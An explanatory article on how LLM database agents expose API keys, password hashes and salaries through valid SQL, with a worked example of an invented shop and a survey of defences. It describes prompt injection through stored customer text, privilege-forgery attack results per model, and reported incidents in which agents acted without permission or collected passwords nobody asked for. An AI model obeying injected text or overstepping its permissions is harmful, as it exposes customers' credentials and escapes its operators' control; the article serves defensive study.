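# How AI agents expose sensitive database columns through valid queries

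## How an agent reads a database, and which columns are sensitive

A database agent is a language model that answers questions by writing database queries, running them and reading the results. Companies deploy them so that employees who don't know SQL, the standard language of relational databases, can ask for figures in ordinary words. OpenAI runs one on an internal data platform that held about 90,000 datasets and served about 4,000 users in May 2026, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*.

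Databases that hold sales figures often also hold password records, access keys and salaries. An agent can return any of these through a valid query, meaning one that parses, names real tables and columns, and runs under the permissions of the account that sends it. This exposure requires no break-in and causes no database error.

### Tables, keys and joins

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the widely used open-source database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Each row describes one thing, such as a customer or an order, and each column holds one kind of value for every row. Keys link the tables. A primary key is a column that identifies each row by a unique value. A foreign key is a column that holds primary key values from another table, such as the customer number in a table of orders.

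The examples from here on use an invented online shop with five tables. The first two list its customers and their orders.

`customers`

| customer_id | name | email |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana Ruiz | ana.ruiz@example.com |
| 102 | Tom Becker | tom.becker@example.com |

`orders`

| order_id | customer_id | total | order_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 101 | 240.00 | 2026-10-03 |
| 5002 | 102 | 75.50 | 2026-10-19 |
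| 5003 | 101 | 120.00 | 2026-11-02 |

Some customers connect their own software to the shop. That software sends an API key, a secret string, to prove which customer it acts for. Customers also log in to the website with a password. The shop stores a hash of the password, which is a scrambled form that a program can compute from the password but cannot directly reverse.

`api_keys`

| key_id | customer_id | key_value | last_used |
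|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | EXAMPLE-KEY-7F3A | 2026-11-28 |
| 2 | 102 | EXAMPLE-KEY-C81D | 2026-09-14 |

`users`

| user_id | customer_id | login | password_hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 101 | aruiz | EXAMPLE-HASH-91C0 |
| 12 | 102 | tbecker | EXAMPLE-HASH-2E7B |

`staff`

| staff_id | name | department | salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya Lindqvist | Sales | 58,000 |
| 2 | Omar Haddad | Sales | 64,000 |
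| 3 | Priya Nair | Finance | 71,000 |

A program reads data by sending a SELECT statement, which lists the columns to return, names the table and may add a condition that rows must meet. For example, `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 101` returns only Ana Ruiz's email address.

Many questions need more than one table. A join, as PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* explains it, combines rows from one table with rows from another, using an expression that specifies which rows to pair. This query finds what each customer spent in October:

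```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-10-01' AND '2026-10-31'
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name;
```

Conceptually, the database compares every order with every customer and keeps the pairs whose customer numbers match, although real systems use faster methods to get the same result. It then drops the November order, adds up the totals for each customer and returns two rows: Ana Ruiz, 240.00, and Tom Becker, 75.50.

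`SELECT *` returns every column of a table, or of both tables in a join. The PostgreSQL manual recommends listing the output columns instead. According to the manual, developers widely regard `SELECT *` as bad style in production code because adding a column to the table would change the results. If someone later adds a secret column, existing queries that use `SELECT *` on that table will start to return it.

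### From a question to an answer

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define it as a search for the most probable query given a question and a schema, the schema being the database's list of tables and columns. With u for the question, S for the schema and q for a query, the model's output is

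q̂ = arg max_q Pr(q | u, S).

The output counts as correct if running it returns the answer the question implies. Neither the formula nor this test includes who is asking, so a system can do the task perfectly and still give an intern a list of salaries.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent what each customer spent in October. The model doesn't know the shop's tables at first, so the agent has to get a description of them. LangChain, a company that makes an open-source library for building agents, teaches the usual procedure in a tutorial. The agent fetches the list of tables, decides which are relevant, fetches their schemas, writes a query, has a model check it for common mistakes, runs it, corrects any errors the database reports, and replies.

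Some descriptions contain much more than others. OpenAI's agent draws on column names and types, notes by people who know the tables, and past queries that show which tables employees usually join (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*). A description can also contain stored data. The schema tool in one LangChain toolkit returns "the schema and sample rows" of any table the agent names. An agent that used such a tool to look up `api_keys` could have real keys in its input before it wrote any queries.

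A designer can shorten the description for a particular user. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) distinguishes a full schema description from one limited to the tables and columns that a person's role permits. The shorter version changes only what the model receives, so a query that names a column missing from the description will still run if the account has permission.

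The model now writes the SQL, usually under instructions in its prompt. Under an example prompt from LangChain, the model must write one SELECT statement at a time, must not write statements that alter data, and should list columns explicitly rather than use `SELECT *`. The model only outputs text, so a surrounding program has to extract the query and send it to the database.

Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool that runs any valid read-only SQL statement on a hosted database, using the privileges of the logged-in database user. The tool returns the name and type of each result column, then the values in every row, up to 10 megabytes. Each value is a plain string, and the format has no field to mark one as secret, so the receiving program gets a password hash in the same form as a city name.

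The surrounding program then adds the rows to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. If the query failed, the program adds the error message instead, and the model tries again. Once the context contains the rows, the model uses them and the question to write an answer.

An agent's answer may leave out most of the data it retrieved. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in such systems, that an agent often retrieves more than it returns. Anyone who can read the agent's logs, tool calls or stored memory may find data there that the answer never mentioned. Filtering the final answer is too late to prevent this, so a column needs protection at the point where its values leave the database.

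### Which columns are sensitive

The shop's most dangerous columns are `api_keys.key_value` and `users.password_hash`. Both are credential columns, whose values grant access or help someone gain it, so a leak does damage beyond the database itself. Whoever holds Ana Ruiz's API key can send requests in her name. A password hash doesn't grant access by itself, but its holder can run guesses through the same computation until one matches. Session tokens, which keep a person logged in, and the tokens in password-reset links are also credentials.

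Personal data are values that describe or identify a person. In the shop, these include names, email addresses and logins. The order history is also personal data because `customer_id` links each purchase to its buyer.

Confidential business data is information that would harm the organisation, or its position against competitors and employees, if it spread. For example, a competitor could tell from a full list of order totals how the shop is doing. Salaries are both personal data and confidential business data, because each figure describes an employee as well as the company's costs.

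Column names are a useful but incomplete guide to which columns are sensitive. To label many columns for an experiment, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, searched the names for patterns such as "email", "phone" and "ssn" (social security number) and combined the results with counts of how queries used each column. A search for "password" or "token" in the shop's schema would find the hashes but miss `key_value`.

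Credential columns can be called sensitive in nearly all cases. A website has to compare a password hash with a login attempt, but almost no question a person asks requires printing the hash. Personal and business data are different because somebody usually has a good reason to read them. "Sensitive column" therefore means any credential column, and any column of personal or confidential data that the current reader does not need to see.

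The right response to the same question can depend on the role of the person asking. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital, where a clinician should receive a medical summary but an office clerk who asks for it should not. An agent can also give a less detailed answer instead of refusing. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a system that can adjust the level of detail to the user's role. In one example, a junior analyst makes a legitimate request for a summary that a colleague receives with client details included, but the analyst's role does not require all of the sensitive data.

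Fei and colleagues give some idea of how often the reader's role determines whether a query is allowed. They took 3,160 questions from three public test collections, gave each database several plausible job roles, and paired every question with every role. The query needed to answer the question exceeded the role's permissions in 47% of the pairs from the Spider collection, 65% from BIRD and 76% from LiveSQLBench. A language model drafted the roles and human annotators reviewed them, so the percentages reflect the test's design and not a real company's traffic. However, most of the questions are ordinary analytical ones, and nobody wrote them to extract secrets.

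Whether data may be used also depends on the purpose. The shop may use an email address to send a receipt, but a marketing analyst who wants the same address for an unrelated campaign may have no right to it. Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to Hippocratic databases, which tag data with permitted purposes at collection and filter queries against those tags. Byun and Li later formalised access by purpose, arranging purposes in hierarchies. Under contextual integrity, a privacy theory from the same lineage, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, how they are related and what it is for.

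Whether a column is safe to use can also depend on the form of the answer. In an example from Miyamoto and colleagues, a policy may forbid a query that lists individual salaries but allow one that computes their average, although both read the same column.

### When a query is authorised

Fei and colleagues state the basic access rule in terms of sets. Let Perm(q) be the set of all (table, column, operation) triples that a query q uses, where an operation is SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE. Let Π_r be the set of triples that an administrator has granted to role r. The query is authorised when

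Perm(q) ⊆ Π_r,

that is, when the role holds every permission that the query exercises. One missing triple is enough to make the query unauthorised.

The October query prints a name and a sum, but its permission set is larger than its output:

- (`customers`, `customer_id`, SELECT)
- (`customers`, `name`, SELECT)
- (`orders`, `customer_id`, SELECT)
- (`orders`, `total`, SELECT)
- (`orders`, `order_date`, SELECT)

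Columns that appear only in a query's join, date condition or grouping also count as columns the query reads. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The natural query joins sales to employees, but the analyst's role has no permission for employee identifiers or departments. The database should therefore refuse the query, even though the SQL is well formed and fits the question.

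Suppose a shop analyst may read all of `orders` but only `customer_id` in `customers`. The October query fails the test because it uses `customers.name`, but a query that reports the same totals by customer number would pass. Whether the agent should refuse the analyst or offer those totals depends on how one defines the right decision. Fei and colleagues judge each request by a single reference query, so they would count this one as a request to deny. Klisura and colleagues would permit it if any compliant query answers the question, but it is unclear whether totals by customer number answer a question about customers. Klisura and colleagues' definition seems closer to what a helpful assistant should do, though it is harder to check.

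The triple (`staff`, `salary`, SELECT) covers both a query that lists salaries and one that averages them, so an administrator who works only with such triples has to allow both queries or neither.

It also takes the role r as given. In practice, the role belongs to a database account, which may not be the account of the person who asked the question. Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agent passes through each user's permissions, so people can query only tables they already have permission to access. Other applications send every query through a service account, a login that all their users share and that often has broad rights. The test Perm(q) ⊆ Π_r then gives the same result for the finance director and the intern.

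A personal account makes it less likely that an agent can run a query whose result the person shouldn't see, but it doesn't rule this out. For example, a support engineer at the shop may have permission to read all of `api_keys` because customers ask when their keys last worked. Answering them requires only `last_used`, but the same permission lets the engineer's agent return `key_value`, and a query for either column satisfies the rule.

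## How an ordinary join returns a secret

On Monday 30 November 2026, an account manager at the shop asks the agent, "Which customers who ordered last week use our API, and when did they last use it?" The shop has taken two orders since those listed earlier, from Tom Becker on 24 November and from Ana Ruiz on 26 November.

No single table holds the answer. The names are in `customers`, the order dates in `orders` and the dates of last use in `api_keys`, so the agent joins all three:

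```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.name, k.*
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
JOIN api_keys k ON k.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-11-23' AND '2026-11-29';
```

`DISTINCT` removes the repeated rows that a customer with two orders in the week would otherwise produce. `k.*` asks for every column of `api_keys`. The database returns:

| name | key_id | customer_id | key_value | last_used |
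|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 1 | 101 | EXAMPLE-KEY-7F3A | 2026-11-28 |
| Tom Becker | 2 | 102 | EXAMPLE-KEY-C81D | 2026-09-14 |

The account manager needed only the names and the dates, but the result also contains two working API keys. If the agent had selected `k.last_used` instead of `k.*`, the answer would have been just as complete and no key would have left the database.

The two versions of the query differ only in the columns they read. The narrow version reads six columns, and the wide version adds `key_id` and `key_value`. Both read the same three tables, match rows on customer number and apply the same date condition.

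Denying the agent all access to `api_keys` would prevent the leak, but the agent then couldn't answer the question, because that table holds both the date of last use and the customer number that shows whose key it is. The agent needs to read the table without reading one of its columns, and a permission that covers whole tables cannot make that exception.

### Why an agent writes such a query

Sometimes the model selects more than the question requires. `k.*`, which selects every column of `k`, is shorter than a list of columns and works even if the model has the column names slightly wrong. Coding assistants have also collected more than a task required. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that an assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked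 live passwords that nobody had asked for.

In other cases the user asks for data they shouldn't see. The account manager might request the keys outright, perhaps to help a customer who has lost one. The request can also sound innocent. In an example from *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a data dictionary (a description of what each table contains) with sample rows for every tax table. To get the samples, the agent opens a restricted table of taxpayers' personal data that the user's own account can't open.

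Text stored in the database can also steer the agent. When an agent reads customers' order notes and support messages, that text enters the same context as the user's question, and the model may act on anything that looks like an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and the person who wrote the message doesn't need access to the agent.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form and a careless application runs it as part of a query. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the input separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all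 the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

The agent could write exactly the same SQL whether the model was careless, the user asked for data they weren't entitled to, or a stored message influenced the model. Better instructions may reduce careless queries, but they won't establish whether a user is entitled to the keys. Checking the user's role won't help when an entitled user's agent reads a planted message. A rule that keeps `key_value` inside the database covers all three cases because it doesn't depend on why the agent wrote the query.

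### The shared account

Many agents send every query through a service account. In *Whose query is this?*, a blog post from the encryption company CipherStash, Brewer describes a support agent that connects as `agent-svc-prod`. That name identifies the application, but the database receives no information about the customer whose question started the query.

The support agent's account also needs to read every customer's rows, because the agent answers questions about many customers over a day, even though each question concerns only one. Brewer points out that an injected instruction doesn't need to gain extra rights here, since the account already has them.

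Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. David C defines it as one where an attacker typically coerces a system with higher privileges into making a request on the attacker's behalf. The shop's agent is a confused deputy if it uses a service account to fetch API keys for an intern.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who is asking. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what the whole system can do, using safeguards that don't rely on a model. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is straightforward when an assistant handles one customer's message, but harder when an agent summarises a thousand messages from different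 customers. Taken literally, the rule would leave the agent with only the rights that all those customers share, which may be none.

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much authority agents' database connections receive. It examines servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call outside tools. A database MCP server is a program that holds the login to a database and runs queries for an agent. From 10,862 servers in two public collections, the researchers identified 272 that use SQL databases and obtained the code of 254.

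For each of 254 servers, the study compared the permissions requested in the setup instructions with the operations in the code, sorting both into reading, writing and administration. In 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher class of permission than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly specified root, superuser or all privileges, yet 31 of those servers contained only SELECT and INSERT operations. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account, although its code only read three metadata tables. The study also found working database credentials written into the code or files of 46 servers (18.1%).

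These figures probably understate the problem for sensitive columns, because the comparison counts a read-only server that requests only read permission as correctly set up, even if it can read every API key in the database. But the figures describe published instructions, and a careful company may ignore those and create an account with narrower access.

The same limit applies to the defence that Ma and colleagues built. Their system identifies the process that sends each query and blocks any operation above the class assigned to that process. It stopped a supposedly read-only server from deleting a table, and it added an average of 28 microseconds to each query. But it relies on other controls to restrict which tables a process can use within its class, so it would allow the shop's query for `k.*` as a read.

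Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by security researchers at General Analysis in which no customer lost data. In their hypothetical scenario, a developer who uses Supabase, a database hosting service, asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant connects through Supabase's MCP server under an account that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may read. It also reads untrusted messages from customers, so anyone who can file a ticket can send text to an assistant with access to the whole database.

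According to *Which Should Your Agent Use*, a comparison by Scalekit, which sells login tools for agents, Supabase now advises developers in its documentation not to connect the server to a production database or give it to end users. The advice is sensible, but it depends on developers reading it, and the server still runs with the developer's own permissions.

### Tests and incidents

Wang and colleagues measured how agents behave when someone tries to exploit them. They listed eight weaknesses of data agents, including the over-privileged shared connection, and derived 14 attack techniques from them. For each technique, they wrote five templates and adapted each one to five business databases, using real table and column names. They fixed all 350 test cases, 25 per technique, before the first run.

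The tests covered four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. BigQuery's agent runs only SQL, so three techniques didn't apply to it. Repeating the full set of cases on DB-GPT with three other language models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

The technique closest to the shop's problem is privilege scope forgery, a term used by Wang and colleagues. Stored data contains a false claim about who the user is or what they may access, and the attack succeeds if the agent then acts with broader rights than its task warrants. It succeeded in 6 to 14 of the 25 cases (24% to 56%) on the open-source agents and in none on the two commercial agents.

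The results also depended on the model. With the rest of DB-GPT unchanged, the forged claims worked in 24% of cases with DeepSeek-V3.2, 16% with GPT-5.2, 4% with Gemini 3 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with Sonnet, DB-GPT was vulnerable to a different technique, in which text planted in the data ends up in the agent's next query. The agent failed in 44% of cases with Sonnet and 48% with GPT-5.2. BigQuery's agent failed the same test in 24% of cases, and Databricks' agent again resisted every attempt.

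These percentages are not leak rates, because a hijacking attempt counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, including but not limited to returning a secret column. Each figure is also based on only 25 cases, which the researchers chose for variety, not at random. Even in a random sample of that size, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

The test databases use SQLite, which has no user accounts, so no database permission could block queries from the open-source agents, which ran locally. The commercial agents ran under their platforms' access controls. Wang and colleagues credit Databricks' result to policy instructions that stay in force throughout a session, and in many of the blocked attempts its agent cited the policy it was following. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the permissions and the instructions separately,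 so it can't show how much each contributed.

All the tests involve an adversary. They don't measure how often an agent writes `k.*` when an honest user asks an ordinary question, which may well be the more common way for a key to leak.

Widely reported incidents don't fill this gap. In March 2026, Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an agent's unapproved action had exposed company and user data to Meta employees who weren't authorised to see it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer had posted a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague had an agent analyse it, and the agent replied without permission. An employee then followed the agent's advice, which left large amounts of data open to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating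 and said that no user data was mishandled. The exposure came from a person acting on bad advice, so limiting the columns the agent could query would not have prevented it.

The lack of a well-known case like the shop's is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because the query succeeds, the user gets a correct answer and no error prompts anyone to investigate.

### Where the key goes next

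Suppose the agent tells the account manager that Ana Ruiz last used the API on 28 November and Tom Becker on 14 September. The answer is correct and contains no key, but the surrounding program has already added all five result columns, including both keys, to the model's context. If another company hosts the model, the keys have left the shop's systems. They may also stay in the context for the rest of the conversation, so the model could print them in response to a follow-up such as "show me that as a table".

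Many applications save conversations so that users can return to them. Some save only the visible messages, and others also save the query results. An application that reuses cached results may serve the same rows to another user. Lahjouji and Colaco note that data an agent writes to long-term memory in one session can surface in another, for a different user, and that agents working together can pass sensitive values to each other in messages.

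Logs that help security teams can also expose the keys. David C advises developers to log enough to detect suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. A full log of this exchange would contain both keys, and developers and support staff who have no access to `api_keys` might well have access to the log.

Stored conversations do get exposed. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that Cybernews, a security news site, found an open storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody confirmed any malicious access. Meta had a second internal exposure in 2026, of data from a programme that tracks employees' computer use. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*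 quotes a security notice about employee data in 45,000 tables, and the exposed data included "full prompts and transcriptions". A key that had passed through a conversation could have been in either collection, though neither case involved a database agent.

Once the shop discovers what happened, it has to revoke both keys and issue new ones, because deleting the conversation may leave copies elsewhere. Ana Ruiz and Tom Becker then have to update their software.

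### What a leaked value is worth

The damage depends heavily on the form in which the shop stored the value.

| Stored form | What someone who reads it can do |
|---|---|
| API key in plain text | Use it at once, until the shop revokes it |
| Salted password hash | Guess passwords on their own computer, with success depending on the password and the hashing scheme |
| Digest (hash) of a long random token | Practically nothing |
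| Encrypted value | Nothing, unless they can also get the decryption key |

*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the current password rules from the US standards agency NIST, requires a website to salt each password and hash it with a scheme designed for passwords. The salt is a random value of at least 32 bits that the website uses in the hash computation and stores beside the hash in the database. Two customers with the same password will almost always have different hashes, so an attacker has to attack each account separately.

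The scheme also has a cost factor, which deliberately slows each computation. Suppose an attacker has a list of ten million common passwords and a leaked hash from the shop's `users` table. With a fast hash, a machine that makes a billion guesses a second can try the whole list in a hundredth of a second. If the scheme makes each guess take a tenth of a second, a customer logging in would barely notice the delay, but the same machine, trying one guess at a time, would need about 11.6 days to go through the list for one account.

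*RFC 9106* specifies one such scheme, Argon2, which also makes each guess use a lot of memory, so it is harder to run many guesses in parallel. For the main variant, Argon2id, the web security organisation OWASP recommends at least 19 MiB of memory and two passes over it, according to the programming course site Boot.dev.

NIST also recommends a second step that uses a secret key, which the website must store separately from the hashes, preferably in protected hardware. An attacker without this key can't test any guesses. This step is particularly useful when an agent has access to the database, because an agent that can read every table still can't read a key stored elsewhere.

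API keys and session tokens call for different treatment. A key generated from 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values. At a trillion guesses a second, searching half of them would take around five billion billion years, so a slow hash adds no useful protection. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) gives this reasoning in a design record for a system that stores only a SHA-256 digest of each API key. SHA-256 is a fast, standard hash function, and a slow one would delay every request that carries a key.

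When a customer's software sends its key, the server hashes the key and compares the result with the stored digest. Somebody who found the digest in a query result and sent it instead of the key would fail, because the server would hash the digest and get a different value. This protection depends on the key being long and random, and WFP warns that SHA-256 doesn't protect keys that are easy to guess. A six-digit recovery code, for example, has only a million possibilities, which a fast computer can try in well under a second.

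NIST requires websites to hash recovery codes and similar one-time secrets, but its list of secrets doesn't include API keys. Most practical advice on storing API keys comes from companies that work with them. Zuplo, which sells an API key service, distinguishes keys that customers see only once from keys they can look up again later. A company can hash the first kind but has to encrypt the second, because nobody can recover a key from its hash. For the same reason, the shop has to encrypt its stored copy of any key it must send to another company, such as a payment provider.

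If the shop shows each API key only once, it can replace `key_value` with a column of digests. The query for `k.*` would still return a column that nobody asked for, but the account manager, the model provider and everyone with access to the logs would hold a string they couldn't use. This perhaps takes the least work of the measures described here, and it works even if every other control fails.

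If the secret is encrypted, what the query returns depends on where decryption happens. Mergify's *On API Keys Best Practices* recommends encrypting both the disk and the individual values, for different reasons. Disk encryption protects against physical theft of the disk. It doesn't protect against the agent's query, because a running database returns readable values to any account with permission. If the application encrypts each key before storing it, the query returns the key as unreadable text unless the agent's own program decrypts it automatically.

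Brewer describes a stricter version, which CipherStash sells. Every value has its own encryption key, tied to the identity of the person or agent entitled to read it, and the database holds none of these keys. An injected instruction could still make the agent fetch the whole customer table, but the agent could decrypt only the values its identity permits. As Brewer acknowledges, an agent working for one customer could still leak that customer's data.

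The shop can't replace salaries with hashes because the finance team has to read the actual figures. Ordinary encryption would hide the salaries from the agent, but it would also prevent the database from computing an average.

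## What a syntax check decides, and why the query passes

Common checks on an agent's query test its grammar, the number and type of its statements, and the number of rows it returns. The shop's query for `k.*` passes all of them, and each check gives the right result for what it tests.

### The usual checks

The database first parses the query, which arrives as plain text. Its parser splits the text into words and symbols and fits them to SQL's grammar. According to PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, the parser either reports an error or builds a parse tree, a nested outline of the query's parts. A misspelt `SELCT` fails at this point, but a misspelt table name doesn't, because the parser applies only fixed rules of syntax. The database checks its catalogue of tables and columns in a separate step, after the tree is complete.

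SQL text can contain several statements separated by semicolons, so a DELETE could follow a harmless SELECT. The one-statement rule rejects any text with more than one statement. Client libraries, which carry queries from a program to the database, sometimes enforce this rule. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions* documents one function that can run several statements and another that accepts at most one, a limit the manual describes as a useful extra defence against SQL injection.

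A SELECT-only check tests the type of the statement. A crude version compares the first word of the text with `select`, and a better one takes the type from the parse tree. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a filter as the first defence against prompts that make an assistant write harmful SQL. If a prompt makes the model write a statement that deletes a table, the filter blocks it before it reaches the database.

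A keyword check searches a query's text for forbidden words. The text-to-SQL agent in *AgentNLQ* (2026) blocks statements that alter a database: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. The forbidden list can also include functions that do harm inside a SELECT. When the developer kakakakakku (2026) tried `SELECT pg_sleep(10)` on a database server that AWS publishes for agents, the server refused it as a risky pattern. The query changes no data, but it keeps a connection busy for ten seconds, and many such queries could slow the database.

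The database can also block writes when it runs the statement. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit, and a program can declare it read-only. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what the database then refuses, including INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on permanent tables and every CREATE, ALTER and DROP. SELECT is not on the list. This is more reliable than searching the text for words, but it depends on the one-statement rule. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a PostgreSQL server for agents, which Anthropic published as a reference example. The server ran each query in a read-only transaction but accepted several statements at once, so one statement could end the transaction and the next could delete every table. Anthropic had retired the server by the time Datadog published the flaw, but people were still downloading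 the package about 21,000 times a week.

A row limit caps the size of the result. The text-to-SQL system described in *SQL Query Engine* (2026) returns at most 50 rows by default so that a runaway query doesn't exhaust the computer's memory. The model receives only three rows when it evaluates a result, which reduces the text it has to process. The AI assistant in pgAdmin, a widely used program for managing PostgreSQL databases, allows 1,000 rows, according to pgEdge's *AI Features in pgAdmin*. A limit makes a leak smaller, but even three rows of `api_keys` contain three keys, and one working key is enough to impersonate a customer.

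The table applies all six checks to the account manager's query, with AgentNLQ's keywords and a limit of 50 rows.

| Check | Harm it stops | What it finds in the query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Malformed text runs | Correct grammar | Pass |
| One statement | A second, harmful statement follows the first | One statement | Pass |
| SELECT only | The agent changes or deletes data | A SELECT | Pass |
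| Forbidden keywords | The agent changes or deletes data | None of the nine words | Pass |
| Read-only transaction | The agent changes or deletes data | No writing | Pass |
| Row limit | A huge result exhausts memory | Two rows | Pass |

The version that selects only `k.last_used` gets the same six passes.

### Two queries with the same form

A stricter check of the same kind wouldn't help. Consider two short queries, the first for the dates of last use and the second for the keys:

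```sql
SELECT c.name, k.last_used
FROM customers c
JOIN api_keys k ON k.customer_id = c.customer_id;

SELECT c.name, k.key_value
FROM customers c
JOIN api_keys k ON k.customer_id = c.customer_id;
```

In simplified form, both have this parse tree:

```
SELECT statement
├── output list
│   ├── column: c.name
│   └── column: k.[identifier]
└── join
    ├── table: customers, short name c
    ├── table: api_keys, short name k
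    └── condition: k.customer_id = c.customer_id
```

The only difference is the word in the place marked `[identifier]`, where the grammar accepts any column name. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) uses a simplified SQL grammar that defines an output list as either a star or a list of identifiers. Neither this grammar nor the full SQL grammar has a category for secret identifiers.

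Let F(q) be the form of a query q, meaning its parse tree with the word "identifier" in place of every name. A test of form is a test T whose verdict depends only on F(q), so T(q) = g(F(q)) for some rule g. Call the query for dates q₁ and the query for keys q₂. Since F(q₁) = F(q₂),

T(q₁) = g(F(q₁)) = g(F(q₂)) = T(q₂).

This holds for any rule g, however complex. A syntax check that blocks the keys also blocks the dates, so the agent can't answer the account manager's question.

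In practice a parse tree contains the names, so a check can read them and test the text as well as the form. Such a check can tell q₁ from q₂, but the text doesn't contain the reader's role or the purpose of the request. `SELECT name, salary FROM staff` is the same string whoever submits it, so a test that receives only the text must give the same result for every reader and purpose.

A syntax check tests a query's text against the grammar, so it can't determine whether the data is sensitive. That depends on the stored column, who reads it and for what purpose, and the organisation that owns the data has to supply this information. In Miyamoto and colleagues' work, for instance, the data provider specifies the disclosure policy separately from the query.

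A query's text doesn't reliably show whether the query returns a credential column such as `key_value`. Knowing that it does would nearly be enough to judge the query unsafe, whoever is asking.

### Why a list of forbidden column names isn't enough

Suppose the shop adds `key_value` and `password_hash` to its forbidden words. The check now blocks q₂ and allows q₁. Adding the words takes almost no effort and stops a model from getting the keys with a query that names `key_value`.

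Blocking queries that name `key_value` doesn't stop the query that caused the leak, because `k.*` returns that column without naming it. The shop could also ban the asterisk, but a plain search for the character would block ordinary sales reports that use it for multiplication or in `COUNT(*)`, which returns only a number. A check that uses the parse tree can distinguish these uses from `k.*`.

Views are harder to deal with. A view is a saved query that people can read as if it were a table. Suppose a developer at the shop once created a view called `customer_support`, whose definition selects `key_value` and gives it the column name `reference`. An agent could then send:

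```sql
SELECT name, reference FROM customer_support;
```

This query's text contains no star or forbidden name, yet it returns the keys because the database stores the definition that connects `reference` to `key_value`. According to interdb.jp's *Overview*, PostgreSQL parses a query's text, analyses what the names refer to, rewrites the query using stored rules, plans the work and then executes it. PostgreSQL inserts a view's definition at the rewriting step, so a program that checks only the text misses that definition.

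Renaming also causes trouble outside views. If the agent writes `k.key_value AS ref`, PostgreSQL labels the result column `ref`, so a search of the column headings misses the forbidden name, although a search of the query text finds it. If an administrator renames `key_value` in the table itself, the list becomes out of date, but the shop's software doesn't report an error.

The list also blocks harmless queries. The shop might have a `settings` table in which a column called `key_value` holds the website's background colour. Changing the list entry to `api_keys.key_value` doesn't solve this, because the agent's query uses `k.key_value`. A parser can work out from the text that `k` means `api_keys`. But if the query joins several tables and uses `key_value` without a table name or alias, only the schema shows which table the column belongs to. A program can settle such cases by looking up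 every name in the schema, but it then needs information from the database as well as the query text.

### How this differs from SQL injection

Defences against SQL injection work well on that problem, and developers who use them may expect them to protect the keys too. Su and Wassermann describe an injection attack on an online store where customers look up their saved credit cards by type. The programmer's query has a gap for the type, which an honest customer's input fills with a number. An attacker's input adds a condition that is always true, so the page displays every card number in the database.

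In the parse tree, the legitimate input fills only the place for a number, while the attacker's input extends into the surrounding condition and changes its structure. Su and Wassermann define an attack as a grammatical query in which some piece of user input doesn't fill exactly one permitted part of the tree. Their program, SQLCHECK, marks where each input starts and ends, and blocks the query if any input extends beyond its permitted part. In their tests on real web applications, it caught every attack, blocked no legitimate queries and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

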